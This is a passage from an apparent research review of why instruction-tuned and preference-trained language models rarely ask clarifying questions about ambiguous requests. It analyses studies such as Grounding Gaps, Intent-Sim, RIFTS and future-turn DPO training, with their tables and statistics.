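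They measured confidence in several ways, including the probability the model assigned to its answer and the share of ten sampled answers that matched its top choice. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

| | Clear questions: PaLM | Clear questions: Flan-PaLM | Clear and ambiguous: PaLM | Clear and ambiguous: Flan-PaLM |
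|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 51.7% | 65.8% | 44.8% | 57.6% |
| Calibration error, probability | 0.141 | 0.098 | 0.316 | 0.356 |
| Calibration error, repetition | 0.103 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.137 |
| AUROC, probability | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.731 | 0.698 |
| AUROC, repetition | 0.830 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.794 |

Cole and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning greatly improved accuracy but made the model's probabilities a worse guide to it. Their figures support this for the mix of clear and ambiguous questions, where tuning slightly raised the calibration error, but on the clear questions alone the error fell. Adding ambiguous questions raised the error far more than tuning did, more than doubling it for PaLM.

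These scores count an answer as correct if it fits any reading of the question. A model that always replies "Aileen Quinn" would be fully correct about *Annie* and could be perfectly calibrated, even though half the users in the example meant another film. The scores therefore reflect the model's knowledge more than whether it answered the question the user meant.

Calibration seems to get worse as training goes further. Cole and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which found that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning together made calibration significantly worse. OpenAI did not separate the two effects, so we cannot tell from the report how much of the decline came from training on preferences.

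### Several readings in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied what happens to the variety that a model's answers lose in later training. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 short contested questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and on 50 open-ended requests for suggestions or advice. As expected, the chat model's answers to the same question were more alike than the base model's.

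The researchers then had GPT-4 sort five answers per contested question into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no. The chat model answered "both" much more often, and did so consistently. A single chat answer tended to include the views that the base model spread over several answers. The title refers to these patterns as distributional pluralism (variety across answers) and Overton pluralism (a range of reasonable views within one answer).

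Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful content. GPT-4 rated how much of a base answer's content each chat answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers that added something new were usually unhelpful. Length partly explains the chat model's good coverage, since its answers to the contested questions were about eleven times as long as the base model's.

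This is the best evidence that post-training can turn scattered answers into a list, but it concerns disagreement more than ambiguity. Someone who asks about dinosaurs on the Ark has asked one question, and the answer "both" describes two positions on it. The experiment doesn't show that Llama 2 Chat would name all three Annies. Lake and colleagues also warn that they used only two datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and that they relied on word overlap and GPT-4's judgement as measures.

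Their second experiment bears on whether the chat model had learned anything new. They gave the base model examples of the chat model's answers, plus a summary of the answer it was to imitate. The closest of five attempts was about as similar to the chat model's answer as two chat answers were to each other on average (0.33 against 0.34 on the open-ended requests, and 0.31 against 0.36 on the contested questions). But the summary supplied the content, and the comparison is between the best of five attempts and an average. The result shows that a base model can write such an answer when it has an outline, but not that it would produce the alternatives without one.

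Entropy doesn't show whether a model lists several readings or guesses one. In the earlier example, where 50%, 30% and 20% of users mean the three films respectively, we can count how often the answer includes the star each user wanted.

| What 20 answers contain | Entropy | Users who get the star they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 star 10 times, 1999 star 6 times, 2014 star 4 times | 1.49 bits | 38% |
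| 1982 star 19 times, 1999 star once | 0.29 bits | 49% |
| 1982 star every time | 0 bits | 50% |
| All three stars every time | 0 bits | 100% |

The bottom two models would score as equally collapsed on Karouzos and colleagues' measure. The table also shows why training might favour a single guess over varied ones. Always choosing the most likely film satisfies more people than choosing films in proportion to how likely they are.

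### How ratings can produce a guess or a list

A standard result describes the ideal end point of training that weighs reward against staying close to the starting model:

p(reply) after training ∝ p(reply) before training × exp(reward / β),

where a small β lets the reward dominate. Take β = 0.1, and let the reward for a reply be the share of raters who approve of it. If each rater has one film in mind and approves of its star, the probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 91%, 7% and 2%. Entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.51 bits, although no rater objected to variety as such.

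Now suppose that the starting model lists all three stars in 1% of its replies and asks which film the user means in another 1%. If 90% of raters approve of the list and 30% approve of the question, the same formula raises lists to about half of all replies and cuts questions to about 0.1%. The percentages are invented, but lists do avoid the disadvantage that questions have when raters compare single messages, because a list answers every user, whichever film they meant. If the starting model almost never writes a list, or the format requires a short answer, the same training produces a confident guess.

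### Simulating the user's reply

Zhang and Choi used the spread of readings to decide when an assistant should ask a clarifying question. Their method, Intent-Sim, measures how much the possible meanings of a request vary, to distinguish uncertainty about what the user meant from not knowing the answer.

1. The model reads the request, with a few worked examples, and writes the clarifying question it finds most probable.
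2. The model plays the user and replies to that question ten times, at a temperature of 0.5.
3. A second, smaller model compares every pair of replies. Two replies count as the same if either one, taken with the question, implies the other.
4. The replies fall into groups, and the entropy of the group sizes is the score. The assistant asks about the requests with the highest scores.

One example of an ambiguous question is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model responded with a question about whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Of the five simulated replies shown, four chose awards won and one chose nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

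Zhang and Choi tested the method on question answering, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and translation. The scores below are AUROCs for identifying answers that a clarification would improve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task and model | Entropy of sampled answers | Intent-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-3 | 0.625 | 0.628 |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B chat | 0.532 | 0.501 |
| Questions, Llama 2 13B chat | 0.552 | 0.570 |
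| Sentence pairs, Llama 2 7B chat | 0.467 | 0.531 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 2 13B chat | 0.525 | 0.544 |
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.531 | 0.512 |

Intent-Sim was the best of four methods in four of the six settings, significantly so in three, but most scores were close to chance. When GPT-3 could ask about 30% of the questions, Intent-Sim achieved 49% of the improvement that asking about all of them would have brought, the same as a simpler method based on the entropy of answers. With the smaller Llama model, Intent-Sim achieved 26%, less than choosing the questions at random.

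Intent-Sim's grouping step may explain part of this. If one simulated user says "the 1982 film", another "the 1999 film" and a third just "the film", the first two replies each imply the third, so the method puts all three in one group and measures no ambiguity. The result also depends on the clarifying question Intent-Sim asks first, because a poor question can draw the same reply from users who mean different things.

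Zhang and Choi tested how well the untuned Llama 2 models use a reply, but did not run Intent-Sim on them. Comparing them with the tuned models would be informative because Intent-Sim relies on the model to simulate the user. If post-training narrows the range of a model's answers, it may also narrow the range of users the model simulates, and the assistant would then not ask for clarification.

### The readings a model knows

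Repeated answers have the same limit as lists, since neither can include a reading that the model has not learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a question's ambiguity in the world from the part of that ambiguity that a particular model can act on. The answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film will name Johansson every time, so its answers will have an entropy of 0 even if training suppressed no readings.

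To find out which answers a model knows, the researchers gave it versions of each AmbigQA question with the missing detail filled in and kept the correct answers it reliably produced. Larger models knew more answers, but even GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, knew substantially fewer than the dataset lists.

The models also left out answers they knew. On 100 carefully checked questions, GPT-5.5 returned exactly the set of answers it knew for 35% when asked once for every plausible answer, but for only 21% when 50 sampled answers were collected. The small Qwen3-4B did better with the samples (25%) than with the single list (15%). Variety across repeated answers can therefore understate what a strong assistant knows, because the assistant may give the alternatives only when a user asks for them.

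Tang and colleagues improved on simple listing, mainly for the smaller models, by having the model check its own answers. The model proposes answers, writes a clarified question for each, and answers that question several times from scratch. An answer is kept only if the model repeatedly gives it again. This removes many invented alternatives but cannot add a reading that the model never proposed. They also tested whether Intent-Sim and three other measures of ambiguity could detect when a model knew two or more answers, and most of the four did little better than guessing.

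Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that the readings annotators list often differ from a model's own. For part of their training data, they therefore sampled answers from the base version of Llama 2 7B, twice in each of ten rounds, and had GPT-4 write a clarifying question to distinguish between those answers. They chose a base model partly because earlier work, including that of Cole and colleagues, had found base models well calibrated.

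Tang and colleagues count only readings that a model can answer, and they note that a model may recognise a reading without knowing its answer. A model must do both to list a reading with its answer, but it needs less to ask an open question. For example, an assistant that has never heard of the 2021 television *Annie* can still ask "Which version do you mean?" and let the user name it.

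## What supervised and preference training did to question-asking: the Grounding Gaps experiments

A model that can ask open questions may still lack the habit of asking them. Shaikh and colleagues studied when in training this habit changes. They saved copies of a model at regular intervals during supervised training and then preference training, and compared when each copy asked questions with when people had asked them in the same conversations. They published the study in 2023 and revised it in 2024, so the models are old, but few later studies have followed one model through both stages.

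### Three grounding acts

Common ground is the knowledge that people in a conversation share and rely on. Speakers build it with what linguists call grounding acts, and the study counts three of them:

- a clarification, which clears up something already said ("Did you mean...?")
- a follow-up, which asks for more about something the speaker has understood
- an acknowledgement, which does nothing except show understanding ("I see")

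Putting "O.K." in front of a question helps to tell a clarification from a follow-up. A follow-up still sounds natural, as in "O.K. Are you happy about the new position?", while a clarification sounds odd, as in "O.K. Do you mean the 1999 film?"

Clarifying questions matter most for ambiguous requests, though follow-up questions can also bring out missing details. In one online English lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, something like a president or mayor, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the same conversation, ChatGPT congratulated the student on a big responsibility.

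### Replacing one speaker's messages

The conversations came from three collections, which covered emotional support between crowd workers, one-to-one English lessons, and attempts by one crowd worker to persuade another to give to charity. Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each collection and cut them to that collection's median length, which was 22 messages for support, 92 for teaching and 20 for persuasion.

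They then replaced the messages of the supporter, teacher or persuader one at a time. The model read everything before a message, with a short instruction such as to play a therapist, and wrote its own version. For the next message, it again read the original human conversation, not its own earlier reply. Each model message can therefore be compared with a human message that follows the same history, and a strange reply doesn't affect later ones. But nobody answers the model's questions, so the method can't show whether they were useful.

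GPT-4 labelled the messages. On a test set that two of the researchers labelled by hand, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.89. For clarifications in the support conversations, F1 was 0.75, but the test set contained only five of them.

The study uses two measures. The base rate is the share of messages that contain a given act. Cohen's kappa measures whether the model and the human used the act in the same places:

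κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of messages on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the act. A model that asks a question in every message has a high base rate and a kappa of 0. In the support conversations, for example, people wrote follow-ups in 27.87% of messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.78%. Two speakers with those rates would agree 67.4% of the time by chance. GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.125 means that it agreed with the human about 71.4% of the time, only 4 points more. Shaikh and colleagues multiply kappa by 100, so this appears as 12.47.

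### GPT-3.5 and people

| Conversations | Act | People | GPT-3.5 | Kappa × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up | 27.87% | 10.78% | 12.47 |
| | Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.05% | 3.14 |
| | Clarification | 3.05% | 0% | 0 |
| Teaching | Follow-up | 12.04% | 11.56% | 16.75 |
| | Acknowledgement | 16.59% | 5.68% | 18.25 |
| | Clarification | 3.77% | 0.57% | 0.36 |
| Persuasion | Follow-up | 8.18% | 1.66% | 2.94 |
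| | Acknowledgement | 6.11% | 1.8% | 25.73 |
| | Clarification | 0.28% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-3.5 almost never asked for clarification. The gap in follow-up questions varied by setting, and in teaching it asked nearly as many as the teachers did. The persuasion conversations provide little evidence about clarification, because 0.28% of at most 1,000 persuader messages is about three questions.

People don't agree perfectly about when to ask, either. For comparison, Shaikh and colleagues recruited therapists and counsellors and had two of them write the next message at 50 points in the support conversations. Their kappa (×100) was 36 for follow-ups, 29 for acknowledgements and 48 for clarifications. The clarification figure rests on only four clarifications in 100 messages. Kappa would be 48 if each person had written two and they had both asked for clarification at just one of the same points.

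The study also measures a general habit of checking understanding, of which asking about ambiguity is a small part. Shaikh and colleagues examined 160 messages in which a human had used a grounding act and the model had not, and found a clear reason in 132. In 12, the human was checking an understanding that already seemed likely, as when a supporter restates a painful story before giving advice. The human was resolving an ambiguity in only 10.

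### Ten checkpoints in each stage

OpenAI does not publish its models from each stage of training, so Shaikh and colleagues trained their own. They trained Mistral 7B, an open model, for three passes through UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and saved ten checkpoints (copies of the model) along the way. They then trained the checkpoint that agreed best with people for three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic preferences, and saved ten more. They ran each checkpoint on the support conversations.

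Agreement with people, measured by kappa, showed no trend across the supervised checkpoints but fell for all three acts across the DPO checkpoints. The last column below is the correlation between the number of DPO steps and kappa, where −1 would be a perfectly steady fall.

| Act | People | Rate after supervised training | Rate after DPO | Kappa after supervised training | Kappa after DPO | Correlation over DPO |
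|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.87% | 20.03% | 15.99% | 18.48 | 15.25 | −0.70 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.89% | 12.08% | 19.11% | 26.92 | 19.33 | −0.89 |
| Clarification | 3.05% | 0.47% | 0.93% | 12.39 | 9.79 | −0.78 |

The paper's evidence that preference training erodes grounding is a drop in agreement between models and people about when to ask for clarification. The study can't show whether models asked more or less often. Mistral asked in 0.47% (±0.5 points) of its messages after supervised training and 0.93% (±0.8 points) after DPO, and these ranges overlap.

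Even that evidence is thin for clarification. One hundred conversations of 22 messages contain at most 1,100 supporter messages, so Mistral asked no more than about five clarifying questions after supervised training and ten after DPO. Judging from the kappas, roughly two of them coincided with a human's in each case. Agreement seems to have fallen because the DPO model asked a few more questions where the human hadn't, not because it stopped asking where the human had. One more match for the DPO model would have reversed the order of the two kappas.

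The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. They measure how steadily agreement fell, not how far, and for every act the margins of error for kappa before and after DPO overlap. Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run resemble each other, so ten of them carry less information than ten separate runs would. And since DPO started from the best of ten supervised checkpoints, part of that checkpoint's lead was probably luck, which later checkpoints would lose regardless of the training data. The fall in agreement on follow-ups and acknowledgements is more convincing, because those acts are common and a second set of models shows the same fall.

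The lack of a trend in supervised training is also hard to interpret because Shaikh and colleagues did not test Mistral before any tuning. If supervised training changed the model's behavior in its first few hundred steps, all ten checkpoints would come after the change and show no trend. The experiment therefore cannot show what pretraining contributed.

### Llama 7B before and after tuning

An appendix partly fills this gap. Shaikh and colleagues also tested the Archangel models, versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had tuned on human feedback from three public datasets. The results include Llama 7B without any tuning.

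| Model | Clarification: rate | Clarification: kappa | Follow-up: rate | Follow-up: kappa | Acknowledgement: rate | Acknowledgement: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.05% | | 27.87% | | 12.89% | |
| Llama 7B, untuned | 3.01% | 14.47 | 15.59% | 18.23 | 15.28% | 22.77 |
| Supervised training | 2.24% | 14.44 | 15.21% | 19.12 | 16.73% | 28.56 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 2.11% | 5.19 | 11.21% | 12.13 | 16.11% | 18.23 |
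| Supervised, then PPO | 2.58% | 6.52 | 12.12% | 13.24 | 14.05% | 19.54 |

The untuned model asked for clarification as often as people did. Published counts of clarifying questions from base models are rare, though this one comes from support conversations and not from paired ambiguous and clear requests. The rate was lower after supervised training (2.24%, down from 3.01%), which at first seems to fit the suppression hypothesis. But with at most 1,100 messages per model, each rate has a margin of error of about one point, so the true rates could easily be the same.

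Agreement again fell at the preference stage, for every act and with both algorithms. It fell most steeply for clarification, though the counts are small. By the same backward calculation, the untuned model matched the human on about six clarifying questions, the supervised model on five, the PPO model on three and the DPO model on two. Shaikh and colleagues summarise the PPO result as an average drop of 7.0% in base rates. That average includes a rise in clarification, from 2.24% to 2.58%, and comes mostly from a fall in follow-ups.

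The base model read up to 21 messages of a conversation in which a person kept checking and asking, and pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner. Its 3.01% rate therefore shows that it could continue a human pattern of asking, but not that it would ask if someone typed "Who played Annie?" with no earlier conversation. The tuned models had the same history to copy, yet Mistral asked only 0.47% of the time after supervised training, compared with 2.24% for the supervised Llama. The difference may come from the training data, since Mistral's UltraChat data is synthetic and Llama's Archangel data came from people, or from the two base models.

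OpenAI's models show a similar contrast. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI trained in an older way similar to text-davinci-002 and its relatives, wrote follow-ups in 29.35% of messages, close to the human rate. The chat version of GPT-3.5 wrote them in 10.76% and GPT-4 in 12.26%. None of the three asked for clarification in more than 0.35% of messages.

### Asking for more questions in the prompt

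If chat models can still judge when to ask questions but no longer do so, an instruction might get them to ask again. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions to check its understanding or resolve an ambiguity, to ask follow-up questions, to acknowledge what the person said, and not to overdo any of these. The share of messages with follow-ups rose from 10.76% to 42.32%, about 1.5 times the human rate.

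The paper describes the gain in agreement as minimal, which is too harsh for follow-ups. Kappa rose from 12.47 to 26.41, the highest of any model in the study, and the margins of error do not overlap. The prompt made the model ask too many follow-ups, but it also made it ask them in better places. The description fits clarifications. Their rate rose from 0% to 1.16%, at most a dozen or so questions, and kappa fell to −1.65, almost exactly the value that results if none of the questions coincided with one of the human's.

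So the instruction brought out some judgement the model already had about when to ask follow-ups, but none about when to ask for clarification. But a human's choice is only one reasonable choice, and a model's question would count as a miss if the supporter asked it two messages later.

### Questions in the preference data

To explain the effect of DPO, Shaikh and colleagues searched the training data for questions. In UltraChat, 11.83% of conversations included any question from the assistant, so supervised training gave the model few examples to imitate. In UltraFeedback, questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones, a difference too large to be chance in a dataset of that size.

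Each pair has one preferred and one dispreferred response, so these figures imply that a response with a question in it was the preferred one 43% of the time instead of 50%. This is a mild disadvantage. In the usual model of preferences, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where r is the reward and σ is the same function as in a probe. A 43% chance corresponds to a reward gap of about −0.29. Strong optimisation can magnify a gap of that size. At the theoretical end point of training, with the same β of 0.1 as in the *Annie* example, such replies would become about 18 times rarer. Mistral's questions of both kinds fell only from 20.5% of messages to 16.9%, so training either stopped far short of that point or penalised questions of a different sort.

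A question found in the preference data may well not have been a clarifying one, because the search counted any question, including rhetorical ones, questions in stories and the habitual closing offer of more help. A response containing a question may also have lost for another reason, such as being wrong. The figures fit the idea that the preference data discourage asking, but they don't isolate clarifying questions, and Mistral's clarification rate did not fall.

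### What OpenAI told its labellers about unclear requests

When people supply the preferences, the instructions they receive matter. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt. OpenAI asked them to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip any prompt where the task was very unclear.

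Both parts of that instruction work against clarifying questions. Skipping removed the requests for which asking was most obviously right. For the rest, the labeller had to guess a meaning, as an assistant does when it doesn't ask, and judge the response by it. The labellers had not written most of the prompts, and OpenAI noted that their reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended. A labeller who has only seen the 1982 *Annie* would rank "Aileen Quinn" first without noticing that the request was ambiguous.

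OpenAI's instructions to labellers for the final evaluations give asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing, and explaining why, as an example of helpful behaviour. The same list includes "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." Together, these rules reserve clarifying questions for requests that make no sense, so labellers would have to guess the intended meaning of an understandable question such as "Who played Annie?" It is unclear how far the rules applied in training, because OpenAI changed the instructions during the project and gave helpfulness a higher priority when labellers were producing training data than in the final evaluations.

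The reinforcement learning itself was also one message long. The training program presented a random prompt, the model responded, the reward model scored the response, and the episode ended. Compare what a clarifying question earns in that setting and in a conversation that continues:

single message: r(question)
continuing conversation: r(question) + expected r(answer after the user's reply)

When labellers don't see the rest of the conversation, a question does well only if they imagine the user's reply and rank the question highly because of it. Shaikh and colleagues add that non-experts who rate a single step may agree on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, which favours responses that address the prompt immediately. Zhang, Knox and Choi change the objective to judge a question by the answer it eventually leads to.

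### Whether reward models penalise clarifying questions

A direct test would have a reward model score three responses to the same ambiguous request, namely a clarifying question, a list of possible interpretations, and an answer that assumes one interpretation without saying so. The nearest published experiment instead used a judge, a language model instructed to grade responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to sort responses to underspecified prompts into those that asked for clarification and those that gave several possible answers. The judge's scores averaged 6.94 out of 10 for the first group and 8.48 for the second.

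They also examined WildBench, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' responses to real users' prompts. Of the 50 prompts they predicted would divide human opinion most, eight were underspecified. In six of these, one of the models asked for clarification, and its response lost five times. If each comparison were a coin flip, the clarifying response would lose at least five of the six about one time in nine, so the result suggests a bias against asking for clarification but doesn't establish it.

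Although judges are not reward models, their verdicts can become training data, as in synthetic preference sets like UltraFeedback. The gap between 8.48 and 6.94 fits the earlier argument that rating single messages favours a list over a question. The experiment did not score silent guesses, so it can't show whether they would score higher than a question.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested reward models on a related problem. They studied pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed in two collections of human preferences, and traced 20% of the disagreements in one collection and 22% in the other to underspecified prompts. One prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described such a server, and the other printed a database prompt and waited. Annotators split between the two responses, which both reflect valid readings of the instruction.

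If a reward model reflected disagreement among annotators, it would score two responses about equally when annotators were split between them. Standard reward models scored such responses as far apart as those on which annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's vote. The size of the score gap did not distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. A reward model that predicted a spread of scores instead of a single number did better, at 0.58 to 0.65. Training against a standard reward model pushes a language model towards one reading of a request that people read in two ways, which explains why it would guess without asking, even with no bias against questions.

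Reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. All the reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers stated with uncertainty. When a correct answer included some hedging, their accuracy in ranking it first fell by 22.6% on average. The same bias may apply to clarifying questions, which also express doubt, but the experiment tested uncertainty about facts and included no ambiguous requests.

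### Assistants in real conversations

The simulated conversations don't show whether the gap matters to people who use these systems. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs from users of OpenAI models and Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person secretly plays the assistant. They report that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification.

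Assistants asked users to clarify in 2% of their messages, while users asked assistants in 6%. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, so on this measure the models asked as often as humans in the same role. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly, since real users make far more open-ended requests. Assistants probably needed to ask more often than the MultiWOZ players did.

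Users' later messages suggest that the models did need to ask clarifying questions. Users reworded or corrected their requests in about 23% of their messages to language models, compared with about 7% of their messages to human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for people playing an assistant. Such an answer can cover several readings of a request at once, but it gives the user more to read.

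The researchers then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in the logs. They trained a model to predict, from the request alone, whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up, and kept the requests for which its predictions were right and most confident. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They behaved correctly on 96% of requests that needed no question but only 2% of those that did, so the score mostly reflects how rarely they asked questions. Some labels are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a request that needs clarification, though many people would want a list of causes.

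Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% when a predictor of the same kind decided which requests should come with an instruction to clarify or follow up. The small model could ask questions once the predictor had decided when it should. The gain is partly circular, because the same type of predictor had chosen the benchmark's requests and their labels.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues trace assistants' tendency to answer straight away further back than the Grounding Gaps study did. They suggest it is unsurprising, since base models already lean towards following instructions, probably because pretraining text contains so much material in that form. The untuned Llama 7B asked for clarification as often as people did, which seems to contradict this, but it was continuing a conversation in which a supporter kept asking. A base model will tend to answer after a page of questions and answers, and to ask questions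 in a supportive chat. On this account, models learn both habits in pretraining, and later training determines which one an assistant uses for a new request.

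## Training models to ask: what it takes and what it teaches

If models learn both habits in pretraining, a little training should be enough to make them ask again. Several groups have trained models to ask, and the amount and kind of training this took are evidence about what the models had already learned. Quick learning is weak evidence by itself, because a model can also quickly learn a surface cue, such as a missing year, that marks the ambiguous requests in one dataset. A model that has learned only a cue should do badly on requests worded differently by other people, and be no better than before at using the user's reply.

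### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained models with DPO but chose the preferred response in a new way. They took questions for which annotators had found several answers and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted.

1. One model writes six clarifying questions, and another gives a direct answer.
2. A simulator plays each user in turn and replies to every clarifying question, knowing which answer that user wants.
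3. An answering model reads the request, the question and the reply, and answers that user.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users who wanted it.
5. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher score wins, and a direct answer wins a tie.

With three users who each have a different *Annie* in mind, the scores would be:

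| Response | 1982 user | 1999 user | 2014 user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aileen Quinn" | right | wrong | wrong | 1/3 |
| "Do you mean the 1982 film?" (after a no, the model picks 1999) | right | right | wrong | 2/3 |
| "Which version do you mean?" | right | right | right | 1 |

Scoring responses one exchange ahead therefore reverses any preference for answering with a name over asking a question, but only if the model can use the reply. A model that knows only the 1982 star would score 1/3 whether it answered directly or asked "Which version do you mean?", and the tie would go to the direct answer.

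The method gives every reading equal weight, so a film that 90% of users mean counts as much as one that 4% mean. As a result, the labels favour asking in some cases where most real users would rather have the obvious answer.

Zhang, Knox and Choi started from base models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B) because developers had trained the tuned versions on the same questions that the study used. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then DPO. The table shows results on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, scored by how well the answers users received match the annotators' answers.

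| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised training only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with an ordinary reward model's rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with future-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The future-turn labels beat the ordinary reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Both methods ranked only clarifying questions, so the comparison shows that the reward model was worse at picking useful ones, but not whether it would have ranked a direct answer above them.

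Another version of each model could choose between asking and answering. Preference training increased how often it asked, from 12% to 56% of requests for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. In the Grounding Gaps experiments, preference training on standard data made models agree less with people about when to ask. The effect of preference training on asking therefore seems to depend on what the labels reward.

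The models learned much less about which requests to ask about. Llama 2's choices matched the human labels of "ambiguous" and "clear" 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate of asking. It did better at answering directly when a question was clear and its direct answer was right (61.9%, against 55.4% for random choices). AmbigQA's labels are noisy, but a model that recognised ambiguity well should still have scored further above chance.

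The gain from asking also may not come entirely from resolving ambiguity, because it was as large on clear questions as on ambiguous ones. With future-turn labels, the version of Llama 2 that always asks scored 38.3 on clear questions and 28.2 on ambiguous ones, compared with 25.4 and 16.8 for direct answers. Zhang, Knox and Choi say that clarifying questions can help models recover correct answers in general. Another possible reason is that GPT-4, which played the user in the tests, knew the answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have hinted strongly at it.

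Zhang, Knox and Choi compared training on clarifying questions based on the annotators' answers with training on the same number based on answers sampled from the untuned Llama 2. Llama 2 scored 25.9 with the annotators' answers and 28.3 with its own, even though the test used the annotators' answers. Llama 3 and Gemma, which had not produced the sampled answers, gained 1.5 and 0.6 points from the same change. This fits the latent hypothesis, since training seems to have worked better when it drew on readings that the model already produced.

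### Fifty conversations

The other studies in this section began with post-trained models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) used Zephyr 7B in *Learning to Clarify*. They call it a base model, but it is Mistral 7B after supervised training on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback, whose preferences mildly disfavour questions.

The training data was PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text. In one, a user asks for a product's net sales, but the table has columns for 2018 and 2019, so the right response is to ask which year the user means.

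Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, extends DPO. PACIFIC labels every assistant turn as a question or an answer, and for each turn Gemini Ultra wrote a losing response of the opposite kind. During training, the model wrote its own response for each turn. If it answered when it should have asked, or the reverse, its response became the losing one. If it chose correctly, the researchers let the conversation run to a final answer, with a simulated user replying to any question. The whole exchange became the winning response if the final answer was good, and the losing one if not.

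The table shows two scores for each amount of training. The decision score averages how well the model handles turns that call for a question and turns that call for an answer. A model that never asks gets about 45. The answer score covers only answers given after a clarification.

| Training conversations | Decision: supervised | Decision: plain DPO | Decision: Chen, Sun and colleagues' method | Answer: supervised | Answer: plain DPO | Answer: Chen, Sun and colleagues' method |
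|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 86.0 | 49.9 | 39.7 | 57.4 |
| 250 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 56.7 | 57.4 | 62.0 |

Training on 50 conversations gave a decision score of 82, and training on 250 raised it only to 89, as the latent hypothesis predicts. With ten examples in the prompt and no further training, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a decision score of 81 to 86, depending on the prompt, but its answers after a clarification scored only 30 to 50.

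But the same pattern would appear if a simple rule could identify PACIFIC's ambiguous turns. A 7-billion-parameter model could learn from 50 conversations to ask about the year whenever the user has not named one.

### Learning one dataset's conventions

In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on PACIFIC for eight passes through the training data. Both models were already instruction-tuned, though Su and Healey call them "base models" when describing the results before fine-tuning. GPT-4o played the user and judged the answers.

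| | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous turns on which the model asked | 0.3% | 68.1% | 5.3% | 71.3% |
| Clear turns on which the model answered directly | 99.9% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| Correct answers when it answered a clear turn directly | 31.9% | 38.0% | 23.5% | 35.7% |
| Correct final answers when it asked on an ambiguous turn | 0% | 28.4% | 0% | 18.0% |

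Su and Healey write that accuracy on clear turns fell by 0.01 and 0.02 after training, but in their figures it fell by about 0.01 for Llama and rose by about 0.02 for Qwen.

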